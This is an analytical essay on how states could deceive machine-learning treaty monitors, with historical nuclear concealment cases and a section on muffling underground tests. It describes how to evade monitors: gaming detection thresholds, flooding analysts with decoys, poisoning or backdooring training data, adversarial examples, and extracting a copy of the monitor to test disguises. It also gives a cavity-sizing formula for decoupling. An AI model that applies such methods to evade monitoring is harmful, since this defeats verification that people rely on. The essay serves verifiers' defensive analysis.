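# Camouflage, Decoys and Data Tampering Against Machine-Learning Treaty Monitoring

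## How automated treaty monitoring works and where it can be misled

Treaty monitoring means gathering evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement it has signed. Most of the experience comes from nuclear weapons treaties, under which governments have checked on one another for more than fifty years. In automated monitoring, a program called the monitor screens satellite images, sensor signals and official paperwork for signs of a violation, and people follow up on what it flags. The state under scrutiny is called the inspected state. A signature is any trace of an activity that a sensor can detect, such as heat, vehicle tracks, a cooling tower or a tremor in the ground.

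An inspected state that wants to cheat can change the signatures, the data or the software that analyzes them. Knowing what evidence a verifier starts with helps show where each method would work.

A declaration is a state's own report of what it has and where. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The reports go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear work. States that have also accepted a stricter supplement, the Additional Protocol, must declare uranium mining too, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring*. A declaration is useful even from a state that might cheat, because checking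 whether satellite images match a list is manageable, while searching a whole country for anything forbidden is nearly hopeless. Any building that appears on no list is suspicious for that reason alone.

National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. States can use them without anyone's permission, and some of the treaties between Washington and Moscow relied almost entirely on them. The IAEA has no spy satellites, so it buys commercial satellite images. It bought 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024). By 2025 the number had passed 2,800, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nuclear test bans depend on a separate international network of about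 300 stations, which detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles that explosions release.

Inspections put people on the ground. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, compare buildings with their declared layouts, and leave cameras and seals behind them when they go. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, Xinhua reported. An inspection yields better evidence than any photograph, but it covers little ground and needs the inspected state to open the door. (One proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, would do much of the nuclear work remotely, with the inspected state's cooperation.)

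Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind: nonproliferation safeguards, bilateral arms limits and test bans. States made at most a few known attempts at serious violations under those systems, which caught all of them, though a violation that nobody found would not be in the record. The weaker, earlier safeguards failed repeatedly. Their designers had concentrated on declared facilities, and inspectors missed undeclared ones.

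### One image on its way through a monitor

Suppose a satellite photographs a declared nuclear site where the state has put up a new building without declaring it. The monitoring process then has six stages, ending with a request to look inside the building.

The first is collection. The detail an image can show depends on its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A hall 50 metres long spans five pixels at ten metres per pixel and a hundred at half a metre. The simplest way for an inspected state to hide work is to cover it or do it when no satellite is overhead. Parada and colleagues point out that the second option becomes more limited as the number of satellites grows. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists describes a recent use of covers in China, though one outside any treaty limit (Korda 2026, in *Eyes in the Sky*). His colleague Hans Kristensen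 found new missile silos there under inflatable domes like those put over tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and blocked the view from satellites, but a short military video from Chinese state media gave the site away. Domes are also easy to see from above, and once analysts know what is under one, they can treat similar domes as a sign of the same activity.

With physical methods such as camouflage and decoys, the state changes the scene before the camera records it. A digital attack changes the image file afterwards, so the state needs access to the system that supplies the images.

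The next step is object detection, in which a model marks the buildings, vehicles or other objects in the image and scores each by how closely it resembles the examples in the model's training data. Two IAEA specialists, Larson and Laffite, built a system to find changes in infrastructure. In *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (2022), they noted that recent building-detection models had concentrated on cities, while nuclear sites contain buildings of many more sizes and types. Labelled examples are also scarce, which Parada and colleagues attribute to secrecy, the small number of historical cases and the many routes a state could take to a weapon. So the model has the least practice on the objects that matter most. An inspected state could exploit this by making a building look unlike the known examples, or by tampering with the examples.

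The third stage, change detection, compares the new image with a baseline, the record of how the site normally looks. Software matches each pixel or object with its counterpart in an earlier image and measures the difference. *Combined U-Net and LSTM approach* (Niemeyer, 2024) pairs a network that outlines features in an image with another that handles sequences over time. The state's declaration acts as a second baseline, since a change announced in advance raises less suspicion. A state can manipulate the first baseline by building so slowly, or so constantly, that no single comparison stands out, and the second by falsely declaring a new hall as a warehouse.

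The system then ranks the changes it has detected by score and passes on those above a cut-off, because monitoring a whole country turns up far more changes than anyone can study. A state that cannot hide a building can try to push it down the queue by making many other sites look more suspicious.

At the fifth stage a human analyst opens the image. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* divides the job into establishing context, collecting imagery, analysing it and drawing conclusions. The first step is the most vulnerable, because an analyst who wants to know what the hall is for will turn to company records, news, trade data and scientific papers, and a state can plant a cover story in any of them. Generative AI makes this easier. Human analysis also has older weaknesses, which are the reasons for using software. *The emerging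 AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) reports that there are too few trained analysts, that they miss subtle patterns, and that they often look through images without a clear idea of what they are looking for.

The last step is the request to inspect, which the inspected state can refuse, delay or narrow. The IAEA has had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since the war of June 2025, according to an AFP dispatch, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (nuclear-news, 2026). War damage and Iranian policy are both responsible, but the effect on the evidence is the same. *IAEA Says Recent Damage Seen To Natanz Entrance Buildings, No Radiological Impact* (Kraev, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency could see from satellite images fresh damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. It could not determine from images what had happened to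 about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Iran held before the strikes.

Unlike the other kinds of interference, refusal is visible to everyone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a treaty can make non-cooperation a violation in its own right. A cheat would therefore much rather never receive a request, and whether one comes depends on the ranking.

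### The detection threshold

The monitor flags every site that scores above the detection threshold, which is the cut-off in the ranking. It can fail to flag a real violation (a missed detection) or flag an innocent site (a false alarm). With the same model and images, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse.

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 sites a score between 0 and 1, and that 10 of the sites are violations and the other 990 are compliant.

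| Threshold | Violations flagged | Missed detections | False alarms | Sites for analysts to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 240 | 249 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 catches three more violations but adds 50 false alarms. The next step down catches one more violation and adds 180 false alarms. The scores of compliant and violating sites overlap, so a lower threshold flags increasing numbers of compliant sites. Violations are also rare among the candidates, which further raises the number of false alarms for each violation caught. No threshold is correct in itself, so a verifier chooses one based on how bad a miss would be and how many sites its analysts can review.

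The inspected state can exploit the threshold in two ways. First, it can lower a building's score without hiding the building. If a hall would score 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, a modest change in appearance is enough, and the image showing the hall in plain view goes into an archive that nobody reads. Second, it can build decoys to overload the analysts. Suppose they can check 70 sites a month, so the verifier has set the threshold at 0.7, and the state then puts up 40 dummy sites that score between 0.7 and 0.9. The queue grows to 108 sites. The verifier can find more analysts, leave part of the queue unread, or return to 0.9, which removes the dummies but also three real violations.

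### Hiding, and showing something false

Those two consequences correspond to two kinds of deception. Concealment removes or covers a signature so that the monitor misses the activity. A decoy produces the signature of something that is not there, and its immediate effect is a false alarm. Disguise falls between the two, leaving the activity in view but making it look like something innocent. Parada and colleagues cite a mild example from Sweden, where a state agency hid the headquarters of a government organisation on aerial photographs by painting over it with trees and fields that did not exist. They warn that a state could similarly use AI to forge satellite images, either to conceal its own activity or to incriminate another state.

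Hiding and false display fail in different ways, which matters to a verifier. Hiding has to cover every signature, and one leak is enough to expose it, as the Chinese video did, while a false display has to reproduce every signature of the real thing. Commercial sensors can detect the vapour rising from a cooling tower or the warm water a plant discharges, so a dummy plant that produces neither looks wrong to anyone who checks for them. A monitor that analyses only the shapes of buildings would miss their absence.

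### Four threats to the software

Covers, dummies and slow construction would be as much of a problem for a human analyst as for a neural network. Machine learning also has weaknesses of its own, which Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sorts into four categories.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples used to train a model so that the finished model misclassifies images. In one version, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in the image. In model evasion, the attacker leaves the model intact and calculates a change to the image, perhaps too small for a person to notice, that makes the model misclassify it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Printed patterns can do the same in the physical world. Jingjie He adds that they could in theory also make a model detect things that are not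 there and overwhelm a monitor with false alarms, though the security implications for satellite monitoring still need thorough study.

The other two threats, data inference and model extraction, are forms of spying. Data inference recovers information about the examples in a model's training set. For a treaty monitor, that could be a serious leak, because the examples may reveal which sites the verifier already knows about and which signatures it looks for. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs and trains a substitute model on the pairs. Neither attack deceives anyone directly, but both can help a state prepare to cheat. For example, a state with a good copy of the monitor could test a disguise before relying on it.

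Extraction in its textbook form requires repeated queries, and an inspected state cannot ordinarily submit images to the IAEA and see the scores. The agency does some of its analysis on a network with no outside connection. The state can observe which of its sites draw questions and inspection requests, but this feedback is slow and noisy. Poisoning requires a route into the training data, which is easier to imagine where a verifier relies on public images and labels. Evasion requires the least access, because the state already controls the ground that the satellite photographs.

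### What exists in 2026

In nuclear monitoring, people make the decisions with help from software. The IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 for a meeting on emerging technologies. Its summary of the meeting, *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, says AI was already helping to pick out relevant open-source information and review surveillance camera footage. It also says AI cannot replace analysts or inspectors, or recommend conclusions about a state's compliance. Its ideas for action include an internal benchmark for satellite image analysis, to test how models perform under the agency's own conditions.

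A year later the IAEA had an initiative, called SGAi, to deploy AI more widely. Yet its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) places machine-learning tools among 17 top-priority capabilities that need outside support, and its longer list includes better change detection in large volumes of data. This suggests that the agency is still building its monitoring system. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its November 2026 safeguards symposium listed the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools as separate topics.

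National intelligence services have more money and images, but the American ones have not automated the work either. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants faster automation, says US agencies still rely mainly on human-centred methods to read imagery, although it considers automated change detection mature. It recommends using machines for the first detection and leaving the judgement to people.

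Agreements on AI itself do not yet have a monitoring system that could be deceived. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks on large-scale computing, including security features inside chips, devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Satellite images are only a supplement in their scheme, but one of the tasks they list is making sure that no one has a hidden AI data centre, which is the same problem that undeclared facilities pose in nuclear monitoring.

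Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in mid-November that Presidents Trump and Xi might use that week's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to discuss a channel for reporting AI incidents. The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987. Such a channel carries messages between governments but doesn't require either side to let the other check anything.

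## How India, Syria, Iraq and Iran hid nuclear work

No verifier yet depends on an automated monitor, so the evidence on concealment comes from nuclear programmes monitored by people. India, Syria, Iraq and Iran are the best-documented cases. India hid its work from American satellites. Syria, Iraq and Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and also hid theirs from the IAEA.

### India, 1995 and 1998

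India never signed the treaty, so its nuclear tests did not violate it. But US agencies watched its test site at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, much as a verifier would. In late 1995, their satellite images showed trucks, people and rearranged cables. Engineers run cables down the shaft of an underground test to measure the explosion, so analysts took the cables as a sign that a test was coming.

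The images were harder to read than later accounts suggest. Burr (2013), who edited declassified emails from those weeks for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, quotes analysts who found the pictures "as clear as mud". When one cable seemed to change shape, the analysts could not tell whether someone had moved it or the satellite had photographed it from a new angle.

The US government acted on the pictures anyway. In December, Ambassador Frank Wisner showed one to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. India did not test, but Clark (2021) argues in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that the Indian government learned from the protest which movements of vehicles and equipment had revealed its preparations.

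A new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee applied that lesson in 1998. Crews worked at night and put heavy equipment back in its old place by dawn, so each day's image matched the one before. Netting hid the shafts, and sand and plants hid the cables. Visiting scientists wore fatigues to pass for the soldiers who maintained the range. Few ministers knew of the plan, radio messages used code words, and diplomats assured Washington that there would be no surprise tests.

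India also used a decoy to draw US satellites away from Pokhran. At Chandipur, a missile range more than a thousand miles away, it prepared to test a small air-defence missile but brought in extra equipment to make the work look like preparations for a longer-range ballistic missile. Clark cites press reports that the US then concentrated its satellites on Chandipur and covered Pokhran little or not at all.

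On 11 May India exploded three devices underground. The US government found out from seismic recordings and the Indian government's announcement.

It is unclear how much the concealment at Pokhran contributed to the US failure to foresee India's tests. Burr writes that satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. If so, satellites were still photographing the site, and the crews had left visible signs of their work. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, says the agencies checked the site regularly but not constantly. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official review, said the agencies were collecting far more imagery than they could read.

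There were also warnings outside the imagery. Vajpayee's party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. In 1996, while out of office, he had asked Wisner what would happen if India began underground tests, and the embassy concluded that he favoured a test. Best blames the failure to expect one on a habit of dismissing moves that look irrational from Washington. Some specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory also thought India's scientists knew their capability was too weak to risk a test. India therefore deceived an observer that had too few image analysts and did not expect a test.

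### Syria's reactor

Syria had to declare any reactor it built, but in about 2001 it secretly began building one at al-Kibar, in a canyon near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The design closely resembled North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, which is easy to recognise from the air by its tall ventilation stack and separate cooling tower.

Once the main hall of Syria's reactor was up, the builders added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which hid its distinctive outline and made it look like a plain box. US officials showed pictures of both stages in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008) summarises a study of the other measures by David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. Much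 of the plant was in deep underground chambers, and the power lines ran through trenches. River water cooled the plant, so it needed no cooling tower, and air entered through wall openings that were not visible in satellite images.

Syria also did without the fences and anti-aircraft missiles that usually surround a valuable site, according to *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019). This removed another sign that could have given the site away, but it left the reactor undefended.

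US agencies had been following contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and Syria for years. By 2005 they had narrowed the search to the region, and an image search then found a large building. Without the earlier reports, analysts would have had no particular reason to study that stretch of desert, but even with those reports they could not identify the building from the image.

Photographs taken on the ground settled whether the building was a reactor. Oleson writes that in March 2007 Israeli agents in Vienna copied almost three dozen of them from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Some accounts place the operation in London. The photographs showed the reactor under construction, before Syria added the false walls. American analysts matched the doors, windows and ducts in them to the satellite images. A team ordered to challenge the finding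 eventually conceded that the building was either a nuclear reactor or a fake one.

CIA director Michael Hayden later said that the agency would soon have reached the same answer without the photographs. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he pointed to the pipes for a massive cooling system that Syria laid to the river in spring 2007. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the site, distrusted an account so flattering to the agency. Even if Hayden was right, the warning would have come late. The pipeline and pump house were complete by early August, and Syria then needed no further visible construction before starting the reactor, which Israel bombed on 6 September.

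Many outside experts were unconvinced even after the strike. According to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear security, the sceptics included Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified the building on commercial images that October, but only after an extensive search for a target they knew Israel had hit. The physicist James Acton had been arguing that if the building was a reactor, it could not be close to completion, because it had no stack. Acton (2008), in *Syria's Short Stack*, admitted that he had been wrong, because the builders had hidden the stack. An image model that had learned what reactors look like from Yongbyon and similar sites could easily make the same mistake.

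Syria then tried to remove the evidence. Within seven weeks, it covered the ruins with tarpaulins, took out equipment, blew up what remained and buried the site. The demolition partly backfired because it stripped away the light outer structure and exposed the heavy concrete around the reactor vessel and heat exchangers, where analysts had expected it from the photographs.

IAEA inspectors were allowed one visit, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria attributed to Israeli munitions. Syria said the pumps by the river served a civilian treatment plant five kilometres away. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reported that no pipe had connected them to that plant before the bombing. Syria added the connection afterwards and removed parts of the pipe that had carried water from the building back to the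 river. The pumps had enough capacity to cool a Yongbyon-type reactor. The IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

Kelley (2015), a former IAEA official, disputed much of this reasoning in *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*. He accepted that the building was presumably a reactor but argued that the pump house could not have been its main source of cooling, because it had no guards or reserve tank and would have sent untreated river water uphill. He also wrote that US agencies had only low confidence that the building was a reactor, but this misread the 2008 briefing. Officials there had the highest confidence in that finding and low confidence only that Syria meant to use the plutonium for weapons.

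After the Assad government fell in late 2024, excavation at al-Kibar ended the argument by exposing cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to an IAEA report (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The agency also verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a second site, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. The new government had disclosed that site in a letter in July, and inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" but would not judge what the old government had intended. He said it was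 very possible that the old government had set off explosions to hinder an investigation (Al-Monitor, 2026).

Syria hid its fuel much better than its reactor. At the 2008 briefing, journalists asked repeatedly where the fuel would have come from, and the officials had no answer they could share. The IAEA asked for years to visit three other sites allegedly connected to al-Kibar, and Syria refused. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples taken in 2024 showed processed uranium at one of them. The fuel rods emerged only after a change of government, almost 19 years after the air strike.

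### Iraq's magnets

Iraq's main advantage was choosing a method nobody was looking for. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges. It worked on those too, but from 1982 it put its main effort into electromagnetic separation, in which a strong magnetic field splits a beam of uranium ions by weight. The United States had used these machines, called calutrons, for the first atomic bombs and then abandoned them. American analysts had ruled them out for Iraq as slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

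Davis and Kay, who had both inspected the sites, call this a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). Iraq had improved the old machines with modern electronics. At its design output, the plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, but only 8 of its 70 planned separators were working when the Gulf War began in January 1991.

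Calutrons use an enormous amount of electricity, and Tarmiya's supply came through an underground line from a substation several kilometres away. The site had no air defences and few fences, though the surrounding area turned out to be a military exclusion zone. Iraq bought ordinary components that export controls did not cover. It ordered the magnets' large iron cores from Europe in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. It decided against gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method, partly because the purchases would have attracted attention.

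While Iraq hid its nuclear work, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, the research centre where Iraq developed the calutrons. But they inspected only the declared facilities, which occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). The agency had the legal power to demand a special inspection elsewhere but had never used it.

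US planners discovered Tarmiya's importance partly by accident. They had thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. A plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out. This reaction persuaded the Americans that the building was important, and they bombed the complex heavily, still without knowing what it was for.

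After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and admit inspectors. The first nuclear team arrived in May 1991 and found empty buildings, burned records and rubble brought in from elsewhere to cover the traces. Iraq said Tarmiya made electrical transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had a far larger power supply than a transformer factory would need.

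An Iraqi engineer then defected and described the electromagnetic project. Around the same time, just after the inspectors left, reconnaissance images showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme looked at the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped identify the process.

The second team looked for the discs, which were parts of the magnets. Until then inspectors had always given at least six hours' notice, and Iraq had used that time to hide equipment. On 23 June guards turned the team away from a military site where the equipment was stored, and when they let it in three days later the site was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at another camp, near Fallujah. While the guards argued at the gate, members of the team climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back.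 Others drove round the camp and came under fire as they photographed the convoy. Iraq later showed the inspectors a substitute convoy that did not contain the items in the photographs.

On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It had hidden the programme through nine years of routine monitoring, but for less than two months once intrusive inspections began. A treaty verifier should not expect such inspection powers. Iraq accepted them after losing a war, and even then it obstructed the inspectors.

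### Iran before and after the strikes

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which had large underground halls. Iran replied that under its version of the safeguards rules it did not have to report a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. Iran therefore exploited a gap in the declaration rules as well as the lack of visible machinery.

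Iran built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Overhead images can show tunnels being dug, but not whether the rooms inside hold centrifuges or conventional weapons. Western intelligence services had been studying the site for some time before the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently after learning that Western governments knew of it.

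Some Iranian work is even harder to detect in satellite images. The officials who briefed journalists about Syria in 2008 also said that Iran had secretly tried to design a warhead, then halted the effort. Weapon design needs offices and computers, and a satellite image of an office building shows little about the work inside.

Iran has also cleaned sites before inspectors arrived, with mixed results. In 2003 it delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building, but inspectors' swabs still found particles of enriched uranium. At Turquzabad, a warehouse site that Israel named in 2018, containers disappeared before the IAEA arrived, but samples still showed processed uranium. At Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, Iran tore down the buildings and removed soil. Satellite images clearly showed the demolition. Samples from 2004 contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA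 warned that clearing the site would have made any traces hard to find, so the result was weak evidence that no nuclear work had happened there.

Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has covered some of what remains. It filled entrances to the tunnels at Isfahan, where it had stored enriched uranium, with earth. By January 2026, commercial images showed new roofs over damaged buildings at Isfahan and Natanz. The purpose is uncertain, because soil in a tunnel entrance also protects against another attack and a roof also keeps off the weather. But both block the view from above while inspectors cannot get in. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the IAEA reported progress on Syria in September 2026 but none on Iran.

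The locations of Iran's sites are already known, so Iran now has to hide whether anyone is recovering uranium from them. A monitor that counts new roofs and vehicles can show activity at the sites, but not whether that activity includes recovering uranium.

### What made concealment work

Two explanations recur in accounts of these cases: the state knew what analysts were looking for, and the watcher depended on a single source.

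| Case | What the state hid | What missed it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1998 | Shafts, cables, changes at the test site | Satellite images and their analysts | The explosions |
| Syria, reactor | Outline, stack, cooling, power lines | Satellite images | Photographs from the ground |
| Syria, fuel | Factory and store | IAEA inspections and foreign intelligence | A new government |
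| Iraq | Purpose of the plant, power supply, purchases | Routine inspections, intelligence estimates | A defector, then an unannounced inspection |
| Iran, Natanz and Fordow | Underground enrichment halls | Declarations | An exile group and foreign intelligence |

India's case provides the strongest support for the first explanation because it comes close to a before-and-after comparison. India prepared for the same kind of test at the same site under the same satellites in 1995 and 1998. Analysts raised the alarm in 1995 but missed the preparations in 1998, after the United States had shown India a picture. But the government had also changed between the two attempts, and Chandipur may have drawn satellites away. India could also have learned from the press, since the *New York Times* reported the suspected preparations in December 1995.

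The other states had no such disclosure and did not need one. Anyone who has seen pictures of Yongbyon knows that a reactor of that type has a stack and a cooling tower. Iraq could read export-control lists and knew which parts of Tuwaitha the inspectors visited. Secrecy therefore protects only the verification criteria that a competent engineer could not guess.

States that knew the criteria also failed at times. Iraq knew that it was under observation in 1991 but still dug up and moved its magnets in view of reconnaissance cameras, because inspectors were closing in. Iran failed at Kalaye even though it knew that inspectors would take swabs there. Concealment worked better when the state planned it from the start, as Syria did when it put much of its reactor underground, than when the state had to move or destroy things in a hurry.

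However, a verifier that never shows a state the evidence cannot easily demand an explanation or win over other governments. Many observers credited the 1995 protest with stopping a test, which would justify the lost surveillance advantage. But the records that Burr published suggest that Narasimha Rao, then prime minister, had let his scientists prepare without deciding to go ahead. If so, the United States may have revealed its methods to prevent a test that was not going to happen.

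The second explanation fits more of the evidence. Clark blames the 1998 surprise partly on reliance on imagery. The effect of adding a source is unusually clear in Syria. Analysts had a good picture of the building in 2006 but could not identify it until the following year, when the ground photographs let them do so with near certainty. In Iraq, the defector's account helped explain images and power supplies that had puzzled inspectors.

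But sources are of little use if analysts reject what they imply. The United States had several in India, including a public manifesto, and its analysts still did not expect a test. Experts on Iraq had dismissed calutrons, and Acton had assumed that a nearly finished reactor must have a visible stack. In all three cases, an assumption about what cheating would look like helped the state hide its work. A monitor trained only on past programmes would have the same kind of assumption built into its scores, and would apply it to every image.

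### The cases nobody has found

These cases are known because the concealment eventually failed or, in India's case, because the state ended it by carrying out a nuclear test. Programmes that stayed hidden are missing from the record, so the known cases are not a fair sample of all attempts and cannot be used to estimate how often states succeed.

The effect also distorts the second explanation. A hidden site usually becomes known when a new source turns up, such as a defector or a stolen file. Without such a source, there would be no case to study, so a second source looks decisive in nearly every known case. The Syrian comparison is better evidence because analysts looked at the same building before and after the photographs arrived.

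Estimates of how long a state can hide something have a similar bias. Inspectors exposed Iraq's electromagnetic programme after about nine years, and foreign agencies identified Syria's reactor after about six. An average of such figures in 2025 would have left out Syria's fuel rods, which were still hidden behind walls. The average will tend to be too short because the sites that stay secret longest are the last to enter it.

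Some suspicions also stay unresolved for years. The Institute for Science and International Security examined a claim that Syria was keeping 8,000 fuel rods at an underground site near Qusayr. Commercial images showed large amounts of excavated rock, carted away and camouflaged. The institute asked for an inspection with good reason, but the images could not show what was underground.

A verifier cannot correct for the missing cases by treating every gap in the evidence as proof of hiding. Iraq's success at hiding nuclear work before 1991 made it easier to believe later claims that it was still concealing weapons. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded over alleged stockpiles of banned weapons, but their search teams found none. When Israel brought its photographs of al-Kibar to Washington four years later, President Bush, with that mistake in mind, told his intelligence chiefs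 to verify them before he would act.

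## Testing verification by planning the cheating: the case of muffled nuclear tests

Verifiers also plan the cheating themselves, because the known cases leave out the best-hidden violations. They choose a violation, work out how a state would hide it, and check whether the monitoring system would catch it. Arms control specialists call such a plan an evasion scenario. The founding example is a nuclear test set off in a huge underground cavity to muffle it.

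In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began the first negotiations on a test ban, which seismic stations would help to police, since an underground explosion shakes the Earth much as an earthquake does. That year the weapons physicist Edward Teller suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation look for ways to hide an explosion from such a network. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) reports that Albert Latter and three colleagues published their answer in March 1959. They calculated that setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity could weaken the seismic waves by a factor of up to 300. The technique became known as decoupling, because the cavity separates the explosion from the rock.

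### Why a large cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, called a "tamped" explosion, engineers pack the device tightly into the rock. The blast melts and crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it outward permanently, leaving a new cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment explains in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, that the strength of the low-frequency seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of the new cavity.

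If the device hangs in a large hole instead, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. The larger the hole, the lower the pressure on its wall. Rock returns to its original shape after being stressed, as long as the stress stays below its elastic limit. Once the hole is big enough to keep the wall below that limit, the explosion creates hardly any new cavity, and enlarging the hole further does not make the waves any weaker.

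The pressure depends on energy divided by volume, so twice the yield (the energy of the explosion) needs twice the volume. The radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. For salt at a depth of about a kilometre, the Office of Technology Assessment gives a minimum radius in metres of

r = 25 × W^(1/3),

where W is the yield in kilotons. One kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

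The first calculations left a lot out. In the same month as Latter's group, a US government panel reported that muffling could in theory reduce a test's seismic signal by a factor of about 700 compared with Rainier, an American test of 1957. If the planned network could detect 5 kilotons, a state could in principle hide 3.5 megatons. But the panel's report, which its chairman sent to the White House (Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*), also estimated that muffling 7 kilotons would take a hole of a million cubic metres. At that rate, 3.5 megatons would need a hole 500 times as large. The panel admitted it was "entirely ignorant" of how often rock has cracks, which could spoil the muffling.

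The first experiments, the Cowboy series, used chemical charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds in two spherical salt cavities. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, reported that a charge packed into salt made waves about 120 times as strong as the same charge did in a sufficiently large cavity. He kept the figure of 300 for a nuclear bomb in a salt cavity compared with one packed into Nevada's volcanic rock. Seismologists later found that chemical explosives work less efficiently in a large cavity, and correcting for this lowered the Cowboy figure to about 70.

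### Salmon and Sterling

The best evidence comes from two nuclear explosions in the Tatum salt dome in southern Mississippi. In 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons, about 820 metres down, which left a stable cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966 the United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling inside that cavity. The design also included a chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby drill hole for comparison, according to *Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967). Because the explosions were in the same salt dome, differences in geology could not explain much of the difference in the signals.

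After allowing for the difference in yield, the reduction was a factor of about 72, with an uncertainty of 8, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). A calculation made just before the test had predicted about 125. Denny and Goodman (1990) reanalysed both explosions and confirmed that the cavity had responded much as theory predicted. They also concluded that a larger cavity could not have raised the reduction much above 70.

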